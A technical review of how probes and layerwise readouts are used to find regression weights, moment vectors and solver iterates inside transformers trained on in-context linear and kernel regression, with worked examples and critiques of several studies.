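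Gupta and colleagues compared probes of increasing depth. R-squared fell as they added hidden layers, and they took this as evidence that TabPFN encodes the coefficients linearly. But a deeper probe can approximate almost anything a shallower one computes, so a lower score mainly indicates overfitting or poor training. The fact that depth didn't improve the score is consistent with a linear encoding, but the drop in score is not additional evidence for one.

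### Taylor probes and reverse probes

A general network is one way to look for a nonlinear encoding. Kantamneni and colleagues devised a more readable alternative, the Taylor probe, for targets that are single numbers. For each sequence, the researcher computes the powers w, w², …, w^k. Canonical correlation analysis then finds coefficients a and b that maximise the correlation between

a_1 w + a_2 w² + … + a_k w^k  and  b·h

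where h is the hidden state. The probe stays linear in the hidden state, and all the flexibility is on the side of the target. Suppose a state contains only w², with w symmetric about zero. A linear probe for w scores zero, by the same sign argument as before, but a Taylor probe with k = 2 finds a correlation of 1 and its coefficients identify the format. The sign of w is lost in such a state, so a high score doesn't mean that anyone could recover w from it.

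Taylor probes are poor at separating powers of the same parity. If w is uniform on an interval centred on zero, w and w³ share 0.84 of their variance, so an ordinary linear probe for w would score 0.84 on a state that contains only w³. Taylor probes also become unwieldy in more dimensions. At degree two they include every product of two coordinates, so a weight vector with 20 coordinates already requires 230 terms.

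Reverse probes predict the hidden state from the weight. Kantamneni and colleagues regress the whole state on w and w², so the R-squared is the share of the state's variance that the weight explains. Forward and reverse probes can give very different scores. If a state has 256 independent entries with equal variance and one of them is w, a forward probe decodes w perfectly, while a reverse probe explains only 1/256 of the variance. Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method to check that w isn't confined to an insignificant part of the network, and they treat a high score as weak causal evidence. However, explained variance is an uncertain measure of how much the network uses w, because a network can depend on a direction that varies little, and much of the variance at the query position may reflect the query. Position means should be subtracted from the states before this regression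 too.

### How many sequences to use

An unpenalised linear probe with many features will appear to explain a target that has nothing to do with the hidden states. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, set out algebra that shows how much. They describe the hidden states by their principal components, directions along which the coordinates are uncorrelated in the sample. Least squares then splits into H separate fits, one per direction. If a direction has standard deviation σ_v and no relation to a target with standard deviation σ_f, the two still have a chance covariance of about σ_v σ_f/√N in a sample of N. Fitting a slope explains the squared covariance divided by σ_v², which is σ_f²/N, or a share 1/N of the target's variance. With H directions, the total is

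in-sample R² ≈ H/N

On new data, the same chance slopes make the probe's predictions worse. For roughly Gaussian features, the expected R-squared on an unrelated target is about −H/(N − H − 1).

Guo and colleagues generated 2,560 sequences, held out 256 and fitted their probes to the other 2,304. The hidden size was 256. The probes pool 41 positions per sequence, which gives about 94,000 rows, but rows from one sequence aren't independent. For a target like w, which is constant within a sequence, pure noise therefore gives an in-sample score between 0.003 and 0.11, depending on how similar the states within a sequence are. The upper figure is the score from probing a single position.

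Studies of large language models often use far less data per feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) fits ordinary least squares with 4,096 features to 4,500 samples and tests on 500 more. Emneby and colleagues use 8,000 prompts for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-2-7B, without a held-out set.

| Setting | Features H | Training samples N | R² on noise, in sample | R² on noise, held out |
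|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression transformer, one position | 256 | 2,304 | 0.11 | −0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, number sequences | 4,096 | 4,500 | 0.91 | about −10 |
| Llama-2-7B, birth years | 4,096 | 8,000 | 0.51 | −1.05 |
| Regression transformer, 100 sequences per feature | 256 | 25,600 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

Overfitting also distorts the measured error for real targets. It multiplies the best possible linear probe's error by about 1 − H/N in the sample and divides it by about the same factor on new data. Emneby and colleagues' unpenalised probe for birth year had an in-sample error of 0.067 on a target with variance 1. On these assumptions, its error on new prompts would be about 0.28, so its R-squared would drop from 0.93 to 0.72.

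A regression study does not need such corrections, because its sequences take very little computation to generate. Using a hundred sequences per feature keeps the effect near 0.01. Where data are scarce, a ridge penalty on the probe's weights reduces overfitting, but it also changes the direction the probe finds, which affects later interventions. If the loss is a sum over N samples, as Emneby and colleagues write it, the strength of the regularization depends on the penalty divided by N, so a study should report both the penalty and N.

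### Splitting the data and scoring the result

The training and test sets should be split by sequence. A shared probe uses many positions from each sequence, and if positions from the same sequence appear in both sets, the probe can do well on the test set by learning to identify the sequence and output its w. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), for instance, reports an 80/20 split across 1,000 sequences and takes up to 128 tokens from each.

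Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that a probe can do well by recognizing a task instead of decoding its coefficients. They first fitted TabPFN separately to many datasets, each with its own linear coefficients, and a probe trained across all of them performed poorly even on its training data. They then merged the datasets into one, with an extra column that identified each pair of coefficients, and the probe did well. They say the second probe probably distinguished the datasets by their signatures without decoding the coefficients themselves. The comparison isn't clean, since the first probe took in the states of all rows at once and the second took one row at a time. But a probe could still rely on recognition whenever the same task occurs on both sides of a split.

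If a new Gaussian task vector is drawn for each sequence, splitting the data by sequence also splits it by task. If the backbone was trained on a fixed list of task vectors, the probe's test set should include vectors outside that list. Yan and colleagues found that networks can represent familiar tasks as mixtures of learned vectors and new tasks in a nearly perpendicular subspace. In that case, a probe fitted only to familiar tasks could fail on new tasks that the network solves well.

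Studies also measure error in different ways. Guo and colleagues divide the mean squared error by the target's average squared size per coordinate. For a target with mean zero, this normalised error is 1 minus R-squared, so results in either measure can be compared. *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* divides only by the dimension d. That works for w, whose coordinates have variance 1, but it makes other targets hard to compare. At d = 20, a probe that always outputs zero would have an error of 2,440 on the moment vector after 40 examples, but only 0.05 on the least-squares weights after one example, because the shortest solution is still close to zero.

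A single R-squared for the whole weight vector can hide failures on some coordinates. Suppose a target has two coordinates with variances 100 and 1, and the probe explains 99% of the variance in the first and none in the second. Pooling the errors and variances gives an R-squared of 0.98, while averaging the two coordinates' scores gives 0.495. In the standard setting, all coordinates are equivalent, so the two methods agree up to sampling error. With 256 test sequences and roughly Gaussian errors, the error estimate for one coordinate is uncertain by about 9%. When the input variances differ, each coordinate's score is worth reporting.

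Kantamneni and colleagues average R-squared over context lengths and report the highest average from any layer. Picking the best of many layers favours layers that scored well by chance, so researchers should choose the layer on validation data and report its score on a separate test set.

### A procedure

For a backbone with a hidden size of 256 and inputs and task vectors centred on zero, a basic study could run as follows.

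1. Freeze the backbone. Start with as many examples as dimensions, where, in noiseless problems, the moment vector explains the smallest share of the least-squares weights.
2. Generate 30,000 sequences, each with a new task vector. Use 25,600 for fitting, 2,200 for validation and 2,200 for testing.
3. Save the hidden states at y_n and at the query after every layer, along with the raw inputs and labels.
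4. Compute X^T y/n and the ridge weights (the least-squares weights if there is no noise). Subtract the training means from states and targets.
5. Fit an unpenalised linear probe for each target, layer and position. Fit one to the raw data too; its held-out R-squared should be zero or just below, and anything higher points to inputs that aren't centred or to a leak between the splits.
6. Fit a network with one hidden layer to the same states. If both kinds of probe fail at single positions, try a learned average over the positions up to y_n.
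7. Choose the layer on the validation set. On the test set, report R-squared for each coordinate, their mean, and the score for the part of the weights that X^T y doesn't explain.
8. Repeat with fewer and more examples, and apply each linear probe unchanged at the other lengths.
9. Run a reverse probe from the weights to the states at the chosen layer, and save its predicted states for later interventions.

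## Experiments that decoded weight vectors and moment vectors

Much of the later work builds on a probing experiment that Akyürek and colleagues published in 2022. Their probes recovered both the moment vector and the least-squares weights from a deep transformer, but nonlinear probes did better than linear ones, which did not match the networks they had constructed by hand. Other researchers have since looked for the regression weights in much smaller networks, where they can examine individual numbers. Some of these networks encode the weight linearly, some encode its square, and some seem not to encode it at all. One way of computing exact least squares never produces a weight that a linear probe could decode.

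### The 2022 experiment

Akyürek and colleagues trained a transformer with a causal mask for 500,000 steps on sequences of 40 noiseless examples. In a search over sizes, the best configuration had 16 layers, a hidden size of 512 and four attention heads. Before probing, they compared the network's predictions with those of textbook methods on eight-dimensional problems. The squared difference between its predictions and those of least squares, divided by the dimension, was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. When they varied the depth, one-layer networks came closest to a single step of gradient descent, networks of two to four layers to ridge regression, and networks of eight or more layers to least squares.

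The probing experiments used four-dimensional problems. Linear and two-layer probes were trained on a learned average of positions, with a separate probe for each number of examples. Neither target could be decoded at the input layer, but the moment vector X^T y became predictable at about layer 7 and the least-squares weights at about layer 12. Probes on a control network, trained with one fixed weight vector, did significantly worse. The paper plots the errors as curves, and its text does not say how much better the two-layer probes did than the linear ones.

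The gap between layers 7 and 12 is consistent with an algorithm that computes the moment vector, X^T y, first and the weights later. However, with 40 noiseless examples in four dimensions, the moment vector already explains 0.89 of the variance of the weights. If the moment vector is fully decodable at layer 7, a probe for the weights should therefore score at least 0.89 there. Any later improvement must come from the remaining 0.11 of the variance, or from sequences with fewer examples, where the two targets overlap less.

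The nonlinear probe's advantage could also have several explanations. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that the trained network encodes both targets nonlinearly, unlike their own constructions. The network may hold the quantities needed to compute the weights but not yet have combined them, or its encoding may be only slightly nonlinear. Suppose a network stores the direction of w in four entries and its length in a fifth. A linear probe can't multiply the two, so the best it can do is scale every direction by the average length. For a Gaussian w in four dimensions, this gives an R-squared of 0.88, while a nonlinear probe can reach 1. Without the error values, one can't tell a near-linear encoding like this from one that a linear probe misses almost entirely.

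The learned position scores show that the probes read mainly from the latest label token, y_n. Once there were at least four examples, they could also read evenly from all the label tokens after the fourth. This is expected for the weights, because four noiseless examples determine a four-dimensional weight vector. The least-squares weights are therefore the same at every later label, and averaging several copies cancels some of the noise in each. The even spread would look the same whether the network computed the weights afresh at each label or computed them once and copied them forward. Noisy labels would help distinguish these cases, because the target would then change with every example.

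Akyürek and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They expected both gradient descent and ridge regression to compute the two targets they chose, so decoding those targets doesn't show which method the network uses. They also found that on eight-dimensional problems, the network's output isn't fully linear in the query when there are fewer examples than dimensions. No single weight vector fully describes the predictions in that range, even if the least-squares weights can be decoded perfectly.

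### Looking for a single weight

In one dimension the weight is a single number and each label is y = wx. *Seeing is Believing* studies the smallest version of this task, in which the network sees one example and then a query. Its transformer has two layers and a hidden size of 32. Training assigns each neuron a place in a plane and penalises every connection in proportion to its strength and length, which leaves few enough connections to draw. The penalty raised the loss from 0.00007 to 0.00018, which is still tiny compared with the label variance of about 1.4. *Seeing is Believing* also describes Akyürek and colleagues as having found a linear encoding, which is the opposite of what they reported.

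Several of the remaining neurons at the query position correlated with w, and two pairs (neurons 8 and 9, and neurons 11 and 19) encoded it jointly and nonlinearly.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the network is given only one example. Since w = y_1/x_1, two neurons that held copies of x_1 and y_1 would also encode the weight jointly and nonlinearly. Neither copy would correlate with w, because x_1 is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the network must have processed the inputs to some extent. But it needn't have processed them much. The weights in this experiment lie between 1 and 3, and even a neuron that held only the size of the label, |y_1|, would have a correlation of 0.43 with w. A better test would be to change x_1 while keeping w fixed and check whether the estimate from the two neurons stays the same.

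Kantamneni and colleagues tested which networks encode the weight, w. They trained 25 transformers, one for each combination of one to five layers with a hidden size of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Each network had one attention head and no layer normalisation. The data were 5,000 sequences of 65 inputs, with inputs and weights between −0.75 and 0.75. Encodings of w appeared in a clear transition as network size increased, and they were mostly linear. Including powers of w above the square in the probes gained little.

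They explain the effect of size with the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a larger network starts with more candidate subnetworks and is therefore more likely to contain a good one. Limited space could be a simpler explanation for the narrowest networks. A network needs the weight and the query at the same position to multiply them, and these two numbers would fill a hidden state of size 2.

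In five networks of evenly spaced quality, Kantamneni and colleagues also compared how the network's squared error and the share of the variance of w that the probe failed to explain changed as the number of examples grew. In the best networks, the two fell together. Without noise, a single example determines w exactly, so the improvement must come from the network getting better at extracting w, perhaps because it can only approximate the division y/x and does so badly when x is close to zero. If the network uses w, its predictions should improve along with its estimate of w, as they did. But the same correlation would appear if longer sequences improved the encoding and the predictions separately, so the researchers treat this result as correlational and use interventions to look for stronger evidence.

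The few networks that seemed to encode w² need a further check, since the labels alone reveal a lot about w². The average squared label equals w² times the average squared input, and this second factor varies less and less as examples accumulate. With inputs and weights drawn uniformly from an interval centred on zero, as here, the average squared label explains the following share of the variance of w²:

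| Examples | Share of w² that the squared labels explain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 0.97 |

A network that tracked only the size of its labels would appear to encode the weight quadratically, even if it never combined an input with a label. A researcher who finds a quadratic encoding should therefore compare its score with the score from the squared labels alone.

### Computing least squares without storing the weight

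Kantamneni and colleagues removed layer normalisation to make their networks easier to interpret, but layer normalisation can let a transformer divide exactly. Katsuyuki Hagiwara of Mie University used it to build a two-layer network that solves one-dimensional regression with an intercept. The first version, in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, is accurate only with many examples, because the query gets mixed into the averages. The second, in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, uses a mask to keep the query out.

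Let x̄ and ȳ be the average input and label, V the variance of the example inputs, and C their covariance with the labels. The least-squares prediction for a query u is

ŷ(u) = ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄)

so C/V is the slope, the one-dimensional counterpart of the weight vector. Each hidden state has four entries. The first layer subtracts the averages, which leaves x_n − x̄ and y_n − ȳ at the position of example n, both on a very small scale. In the second layer, attention produces these four numbers at each position:

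V,  cC(x_n − x̄),  −cC(x_n − x̄),  −V

Here c is a tiny constant. Layer normalisation divides all four entries by their standard deviation, which is approximately V/√2 because c is so small. The middle entries become multiples of (C/V)(x_n − x̄), which completes the required division by V. The first entry becomes √2 whatever the data.

For example, take inputs −1, 0 and 1 with labels −1, 1 and 3. V is 2/3, C is 4/3 and the slope is 2. Doubling the inputs and keeping the labels raises V to 8/3 and C to 8/3, so the slope falls to 1. The first entry is 1.41 after normalisation in both cases. A probe would decode V perfectly from the attention output before normalisation, but not from the same entry afterwards, because it is constant.

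The slope is just as hard to find. After the second layer, one entry at each example's position contains

(y_n − ȳ) − (C/V)(x_n − x̄)

up to scale, which is the part of the label that the fitted line doesn't explain. At the query, the same entry contains minus the prediction. The slope never appears by itself, only multiplied by an input. To see what this means for a linear probe, flip the sign of every input and every label. The slope and V stay the same, while every part of the hidden states that varies between sequences changes sign. In Hagiwara's experiments the data are symmetric about zero, so the flipped sequences are as likely as the originals. The covariance between the slope and any entry of the hidden states is therefore zero, and a linear probe has an R-squared of zero. This is true at every position and also for a probe that reads all positions together. V and C are equally invisible.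 Yet the network's predictions match least squares up to an error that shrinks with c.

To test whether training finds this solution, Hagiwara trained ten networks of this size with the mask and ten without. The training target was the least-squares prediction, and a penalty pushed unneeded weights towards zero. For each network, he measured the correlation between 1/V and the reciprocal of the standard deviation used by the second layer's normalisation at the query position. If a network divides by V as the construction does, this correlation should be close to 1.

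| | With the mask | Without the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Range of correlations over ten runs | 0.22 to 0.99 | −0.01 to 0.93 |
| Runs with a correlation above 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| Lowest average squared test error | 0.000058 | 0.00063 |
| Correlation in that most accurate run | 0.97 | 0.51 |

With the mask, the most accurate network fits the construction well. But the next two most accurate have correlations of only 0.46 and 0.35, so they probably divide in some other way or by another route through the network. Hagiwara draws the same conclusion about the most accurate network without the mask. A high correlation doesn't prove that a network divides by V. These attention layers output sums of products of their inputs, so the standard deviation of those outputs may grow with the spread of the example inputs whether or not the network divides by V.

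Hagiwara then took apart the most accurate masked network. Its output is a weighted sum of 204 numbers, four at each of 51 positions, and one number at the query position has by far the largest weight. He used regression to express three quantities in textbook terms: the whole output, the contribution of this dominant number, and the combined contribution of the 50 numbers in the same entry at the other positions. This resembles a reverse probe. The main coefficients were:

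| Term | Whole output | Dominant number | The other 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average label, ȳ | 1.000 | 0.046 | 0.951 |
| Slope times query, (C/V)u | 1.000 | 1.003 | −0.003 |
| Slope times average input, (C/V)x̄ | −1.003 | −0.243 | −0.758 |
| Average label over variance, ȳ/V | 0.000 | 0.722 | −0.720 |

The whole output matches the least-squares formula almost exactly, with an R-squared of 0.99997. The dominant number accounts for all the dependence on the query, while the others mostly supply the constant. As the last row shows, the dominant number also contains a large multiple of ȳ/V, which is not in the least-squares formula and which the other positions cancel. A researcher who probed only the dominant number might conclude that ȳ/V was part of the algorithm.

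Good predictions alone would not have ruled out gradient descent. Four gradient descent steps on the slope, with the best step size Hagiwara tried, give an error of 0.000061, almost the same as the trained network's 0.000058. He argues that two layers are probably too few to perform four steps.

Researchers should save the standard deviation that each layer normalisation computes at each position, and probe the attention outputs before normalisation as well as the hidden states after each layer. Without these steps, how much normalisation hides from a probe depends on the architecture. In Hagiwara's networks, only the normalised numbers reach the next layer. Akyürek and colleagues' transformer normalises only the input to its feed-forward network and carries the original numbers past it, so a probe may still be able to read a quantity such as V from them.

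### Decodings from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies suggest that what a probe finds depends heavily on the tasks in the training data. Yan and colleagues trained 16-layer transformers on six-dimensional regression with noisy labels. When training used only three weight vectors, w_1, w_2 and w_3, the network learned to recognise which one had produced the examples. After removing an average for the position and the effect of the current token, the hidden state was approximately

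β_1 θ_1 + β_2 θ_2 + β_3 θ_3

where θ_k is a direction that the network associates with task k. The coefficients β_k sum to one and closely track the Bayesian probability of each task given the examples.

A linear probe for the weights would probably do very well on such a network. If the probe maps each θ_k to the matching w_k, it maps the mixture to β_1 w_1 + β_2 w_2 + β_3 w_3. When the coefficients equal the Bayesian probabilities, this sum is the posterior mean of w, the best possible estimate. The probe would decode that estimate even though the network had merely chosen among three memorised answers and never solved a regression problem. A study that reports decoded weights should therefore state how many different weight vectors the training data contained.

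With many more training tasks, the networks also handled new weight vectors. Yan and colleagues report that the networks use a nearly perpendicular subspace for these vectors, and that it encodes statistics of the examples linearly. For regression, they take this statistic to be the ridge solution. A linear encoding would differ from the 2022 result, but the difference might be due to their narrower network (hidden size 128), the noisy labels in its training data, or its limited list of training tasks.

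*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) extracts the estimate without a probe. It takes a vector from the hidden states of a transformer trained on linear regression and inserts it into a run that contains a query but no examples. If the vector fully captures the task, the network should predict as well as it did with the examples. The study finds that the vectors are noisy. This test does not require choosing a target, so it could detect an estimate in a format that no probe was trained to decode. But the estimate must fit into a single vector that the network can use without the examples. A network that compared each query with the stored inputs, or that kept a separate residual at each example, would fail the test even if its normal predictions were perfect.

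Gupta and colleagues probed TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data, for the coefficients α and β of the rule z = αx + βy. The probes' R-squared rose sharply at layer 6 and fell at the last layer, but probes for the answer z already did well at layer 5. If TabPFN computed z by multiplying the inputs by decoded coefficients, one would expect the coefficients to appear first. The comparison is rough, because the coefficient probe may have identified each dataset without decoding its coefficients. Still, the order suggests that TabPFN may not need an explicit copy of the coefficients to predict z.

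Gupta and colleagues also gave TabPFN examples of the rule z = ab + c and, at the token that holds the answer, could decode a, b, c and the product ab from early layers. A linear probe can't multiply a by b, so TabPFN must have computed something close to their product in a form that a linear map can extract. They take this as evidence that the model evaluates the expression in steps.

These studies differ in too many ways to show why some networks encode the weight linearly and others don't. No two use both the same kind of network and the same task.

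| Study | Network | Task | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | 16 layers, hidden size 512 | 4 dimensions, no noise | Linear and nonlinear probes on a learned average of positions | X^T y from about layer 7, weights from about layer 12; nonlinear probe better |
| *Seeing is Believing* | 2 layers, hidden size 32, sparse connections | 1 dimension, one example | Inspection of neurons | Pairs of neurons encode w nonlinearly |
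| Kantamneni and colleagues | 25 networks, 1 to 5 layers, hidden size 2 to 32, no layer normalisation | 1 dimension, no noise | Linear probes and probes for powers of w | Often no encoding in small networks; usually linear in larger ones |
| *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* | 2 layers, hidden size 4 | 1 dimension with intercept, noisy labels | Regression of the output on textbook terms | One number supplies the dependence on the query; division by V in some runs |
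| Yan and colleagues | 16 layers, hidden size 128 | 6 dimensions, noisy labels, limited list of tasks | Directions for each training task | Mixture of known tasks; separate directions for new ones |
| Gupta and colleagues | TabPFN v2 | Two coefficients | Linear and nonlinear probes | Coefficients from layer 6, answer from layer 5 |

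## Following an estimate from layer to layer

If a transformer solves regression problems step by step, as gradient descent does, its layers should yield a series of improving estimates. Researchers test this by extracting an estimate from every layer and finding the solver step it most resembles. This comparison measures how fast the network approaches the answer, but it is much less informative about the method, because different solvers that converge to the same solution often produce nearly the same estimates along the way.

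### One estimate per layer

A transformer gives its prediction only after the last layer. To get predictions from earlier layers, a researcher freezes the network and fits a separate readout at each one:

p = a_ℓ·h_ℓ + b_ℓ

The readout is a linear probe that predicts the query's label from h_ℓ, the hidden state at the query position after layer ℓ. Its predictions on many queries give that layer's implied weights, just as the final outputs do for the whole network. In the two-example problem, if the readout after some layer returns 1.5 for the query (1, 0) and −0.1 for (0, 1), that layer's implied weights are (1.5, −0.1), partway to the least-squares weights (2, −1). Each run gives a prediction from every layer, so following the estimate through 12 layers takes no more runs than measuring it at one.

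This works even if no hidden state contains a weight vector. But the readouts aren't part of the network, so they may draw on information that later layers never use.

The next step is to run a solver on the same examples and compare each of its iterates with the layer's implied weights. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The researcher averages it over many sequences and, for each layer, picks the iterate with the highest average, which Fu and colleagues call the best-matching step. If the best-matching step rises by the same amount at every layer, the network and the solver are converging at the same rate.

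They also compare prediction errors. For each sequence, they list a method's errors after each number of examples from 1 to 40, then take the cosine similarity between two methods' lists. Their transformer's similarity was 0.991 to Newton's method, 0.957 to gradient descent and 0.806 to a version of gradient descent that uses one example at a time. All these numbers are high partly because of the task. With fewer than 20 examples in 20 dimensions, the examples don't determine the whole task vector, and every method that has converged to the shortest vector that fits them exactly makes the same errors. With 20 or more noiseless examples, these methods make no errors. The shared errors therefore dominate the lists, and the differences between the scores are more informative than how high they are.

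### What layerwise probes found before 2026

In the 12-layer network that Fu and colleagues studied, the number of Newton iterations that best matched each layer's estimate rose by about three per layer between layers 3 and 9. It then levelled off because the network and Newton's method had both reached the least-squares solution. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. On inputs whose variances differed by a factor of 100, the network's performance matched that of about 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to converge.

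However, the network also kept pace with BFGS, a method that builds up an approximation to the inverse of X^T X from successive gradients. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the network approximates some second-order method, one that corrects for the directions in which gradient descent is slow. In their LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input one token at a time, a readout from the first layer predicted as well as the full ten-layer network. Fitting a new readout at every layer therefore doesn't by itself make predictions appear to improve from layer to layer.

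*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* gives a reason for caution about matching rates. The researchers trained separate transformers of up to 64 layers on problems with 20 examples in five dimensions. At first, accuracy improved with depth faster than gradient descent improves with steps, much as Fu and colleagues had found. But 64 layers did hardly better than 32, and the squared error stalled at around 10^-8, almost a million times the error gradient descent can reach. When the researchers made the labels ten times larger, a 12-layer network's squared error grew by a factor of 10^8. The error of gradient descent or Newton's method with a fixed number of steps would grow by a factor of 100, because their estimates are proportional to the labels. A network could still be running an imprecise version of a solver, since softmax attention can only approximate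 multiplication. But a matching rate over a few layers, on problems like those in training, doesn't establish that it runs the solver.

Guo and colleagues used layerwise probes to find where regression begins. In their task, a fixed neural network turns each input into a vector of features, and the label is a linear function of those features with new weights for every sequence. The probe error for the features fell through the lower layers and then rose again, while the error for the ridge prediction fell steadily to the end. In one 12-layer transformer, the features appeared at the input tokens by layer 5 and at the label tokens by layer 6, and the predictions began to improve at layer 7. The transformer seems to compute the features in its lower layers and regress on them in its upper layers.

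They checked this by cutting another network after its fourth layer and feeding ordinary linear regression problems to the upper layers through a newly trained one-layer transformer, which converted the problems into a format those layers could use. The combination was nearly optimal, but a one-layer transformer alone did no better than always guessing zero, so the upper layers must have been doing most of the regression.

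In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues decoded an intermediate quantity as well as the answer. Their networks predict the next state of a linear system, s_(t+1) = W s_t plus noise, with a new matrix W for each sequence. Earlier pairs of successive states serve as the examples and the current state as the query. At every layer, one linear probe predicts the next state and another predicts

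(S S^T + I/λ)^(-1) s_t

where the columns of S are the earlier states. In the notation of ordinary regression, this is the regularised inverse of X^T X multiplied by the query. The target is a vector and not the inverse matrix itself, and von Oswald and colleagues computed it approximately, with six steps of an iterative method. In the two-example problem without regularisation, the query (1, 2) gives (−1, 3), whose inner products with the two inputs are −1 and 2. These are the coefficients that multiply the labels in the least-squares prediction.

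The two probes test different accounts of the computation. One of von Oswald and colleagues' constructions uses many layers to compute this vector and then takes a single gradient step, so predictions of the next state should stay poor until near the end. If a network only took gradient steps, the next state should become steadily easier to decode but the vector should not. Both probes improved with depth, in networks with and without softmax. Von Oswald and colleagues concluded that the trained networks use a hybrid of the two methods, which improves the prediction and the conditioning of the problem together.

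Both probes also improved with longer sequences, but for the second target this is weaker evidence. As examples accumulate, X^T X often approaches a multiple of the identity, and the target approaches a multiple of the query, which is already in the hidden state. For independent Gaussian inputs and no regularisation, the query alone explains this share of the target's variance:

R² = (n − d)(n − d − 3) / ((n − d − 1)(n − 1))

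For 40 examples, that is 0.87 in four dimensions and 0.46 in 20 dimensions. The figures for von Oswald and colleagues' data would differ because the states of a dynamical system aren't independent. A score there still needs a baseline from a probe that uses only s_t. The improvement with depth is more convincing, because the current state is available from the start.

### The 2026 study of kernel regression

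The most detailed comparison of layers with solvers concerns a nonlinear task. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, trained transformers on labels from random smooth functions. (This is a different group from the Yan, Yang and Zhong who studied task vectors.) They drew each function from a Gaussian process, which makes its values at nearby inputs similar. The kernel specifies how similar:

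K(x, x') = exp(−‖x − x'‖² / 2v²)

The best prediction no longer comes from one weight per input dimension. It is a sum with one coefficient per example:

f(q) = Σ_i c_i K(x_i, q), where (K + λI)c = y

In the second equation, K is the matrix of kernel values between the examples. This method is kernel ridge regression, and it gives the best possible prediction when λ equals the variance of the label noise. Linear regression has the same form, with the inner product as the kernel. In the two-example problem with λ = 0, the coefficients are 3 and −1, and 3·(1, 0) − 1·(1, 1) is again the weight vector (2, −1).

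Yan and colleagues used a GPT-2-style architecture with 12 layers, eight attention heads and a hidden size of 256. Each sequence had 40 examples in five dimensions, with label noise of standard deviation 0.05, so λ was 0.0025. They trained a separate network for each of three input distributions: uniform in a cube, Gaussian, and uniform on the unit sphere. Each network trained for 500,000 steps. They then froze it and fitted one linear readout per layer for another 500,000 steps.

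To recover a layer's coefficients, they submitted 200 queries per sequence and recorded the readout's predictions F. They then computed

c_implied = (Φ^T Φ + τI)^(-1) Φ^T F

where Φ contains the kernel values between the 200 queries and the examples, and τ is a tiny penalty of 0.00001. This is the usual recipe for implied weights with kernel values in place of raw inputs. The penalty is useful because some combinations of coefficients barely affect the predictions, so small irregularities in the network's outputs could otherwise produce large errors in them. Yan and colleagues stress that the coefficients come from predictions and that they did not observe them inside the network.

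The researchers evaluated each network on five sets of 256 new sequences. The prediction error fell most sharply in the first few layers and approached that of exact kernel ridge regression by the last layers. With all 40 examples, the implied coefficients also became steadily more similar to the exact coefficients for all three input distributions. Longer contexts needed more layers to reach the same similarity. The increase in similarity did not occur in randomly initialised networks. It remained when the network's own output layer was used as the readout, and it occurred only for the kernel that had generated the data.

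Yan and colleagues also tested the amount of regularisation by varying the label noise at test time and comparing the network with exact kernel ridge regression, whose λ stayed at the training value. The network's late layers made larger errors than the exact method when the test labels were nearly clean, and smaller errors when the labels were very noisy. Stopping a solver early would have this effect, because an unfinished solution hasn't fully fitted the examples, which hurts if the labels are accurate and helps if they are mostly noise.

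Yan and colleagues then compared the layers with five solvers, all of which converge to the exact coefficients. The simplest is Richardson iteration, which repeatedly adds a multiple of the remaining error:

c_new = c + η(y − (K + λI)c)

A preconditioned version divides the update for each example by the sum of its row in K. The other solvers were conjugate gradient, ordinary gradient descent, and Nesterov's method, which is gradient descent with momentum. For each solver, Yan and colleagues found the iterate that best matched each layer.

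Best-match similarity generally rose with depth for all five solvers, and their scores were almost the same in the late layers. The matching step numbers differed, mainly because some solvers need more steps than others to get equally close to the solution. The two versions of Richardson iteration had the same matching step numbers, since they converge at nearly the same rate on these problems. Yan and colleagues conclude that the similarity supports gradual refinement towards kernel ridge regression but doesn't identify the algorithm. They focus on preconditioned Richardson iteration on theoretical grounds, because softmax attention with scores −‖x_i − x_j‖²/2v² produces exactly the kernel matrix with each row divided by its sum.

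### Why late layers match every solver

The late agreement follows from how the best match is defined. Each solver runs until it converges, so its iterates include the exact solution. Its best-match score is therefore at least the layer's similarity to the exact solution. If that similarity is 0.95, all five solvers must score between 0.95 and 1, whatever the network is doing.

Before convergence, different solvers can still produce almost identical estimates. To see why, split the error along the eigenvectors of X^T X. In the two-example problem, the eigenvalues are 2.618 and 0.382, and gradient descent is slow in the direction of the smaller one. For an eigenvalue s, k gradient steps of size η from zero leave this fraction of the least-squares weights unrecovered:

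(1 − ηs)^k

Newton's method squares the remaining fraction at every iteration. Started from α X^T X, it leaves

(1 − αs²)^(2^k)

With η = 0.5 and α = 0.25, the two methods compare as follows:

| Method | Left in slow direction | Left in fast direction | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, 1 step | 0.81 | −0.31 | (1.50, 0.50) |
| Newton, 1 iteration | 0.93 | 0.51 | (0.56, 0.19) |
| Gradient descent, 3 steps | 0.53 | −0.03 | (1.50, −0.13) |
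| Newton, 4 iterations | 0.55 | 0.005 | (1.44, −0.11) |
| Gradient descent, 11 steps | 0.097 | −0.000002 | (1.90, −0.84) |
| Newton, 6 iterations | 0.093 | less than 0.000001 | (1.91, −0.85) |

A negative entry means the method has overshot. Gradient descent after 11 steps and Newton's method after six iterations have almost the same amount of error left, nearly all of it in the slow direction. A layer with implied weights of (1.9, −0.85) would match both methods with a cosine similarity above 0.9999.

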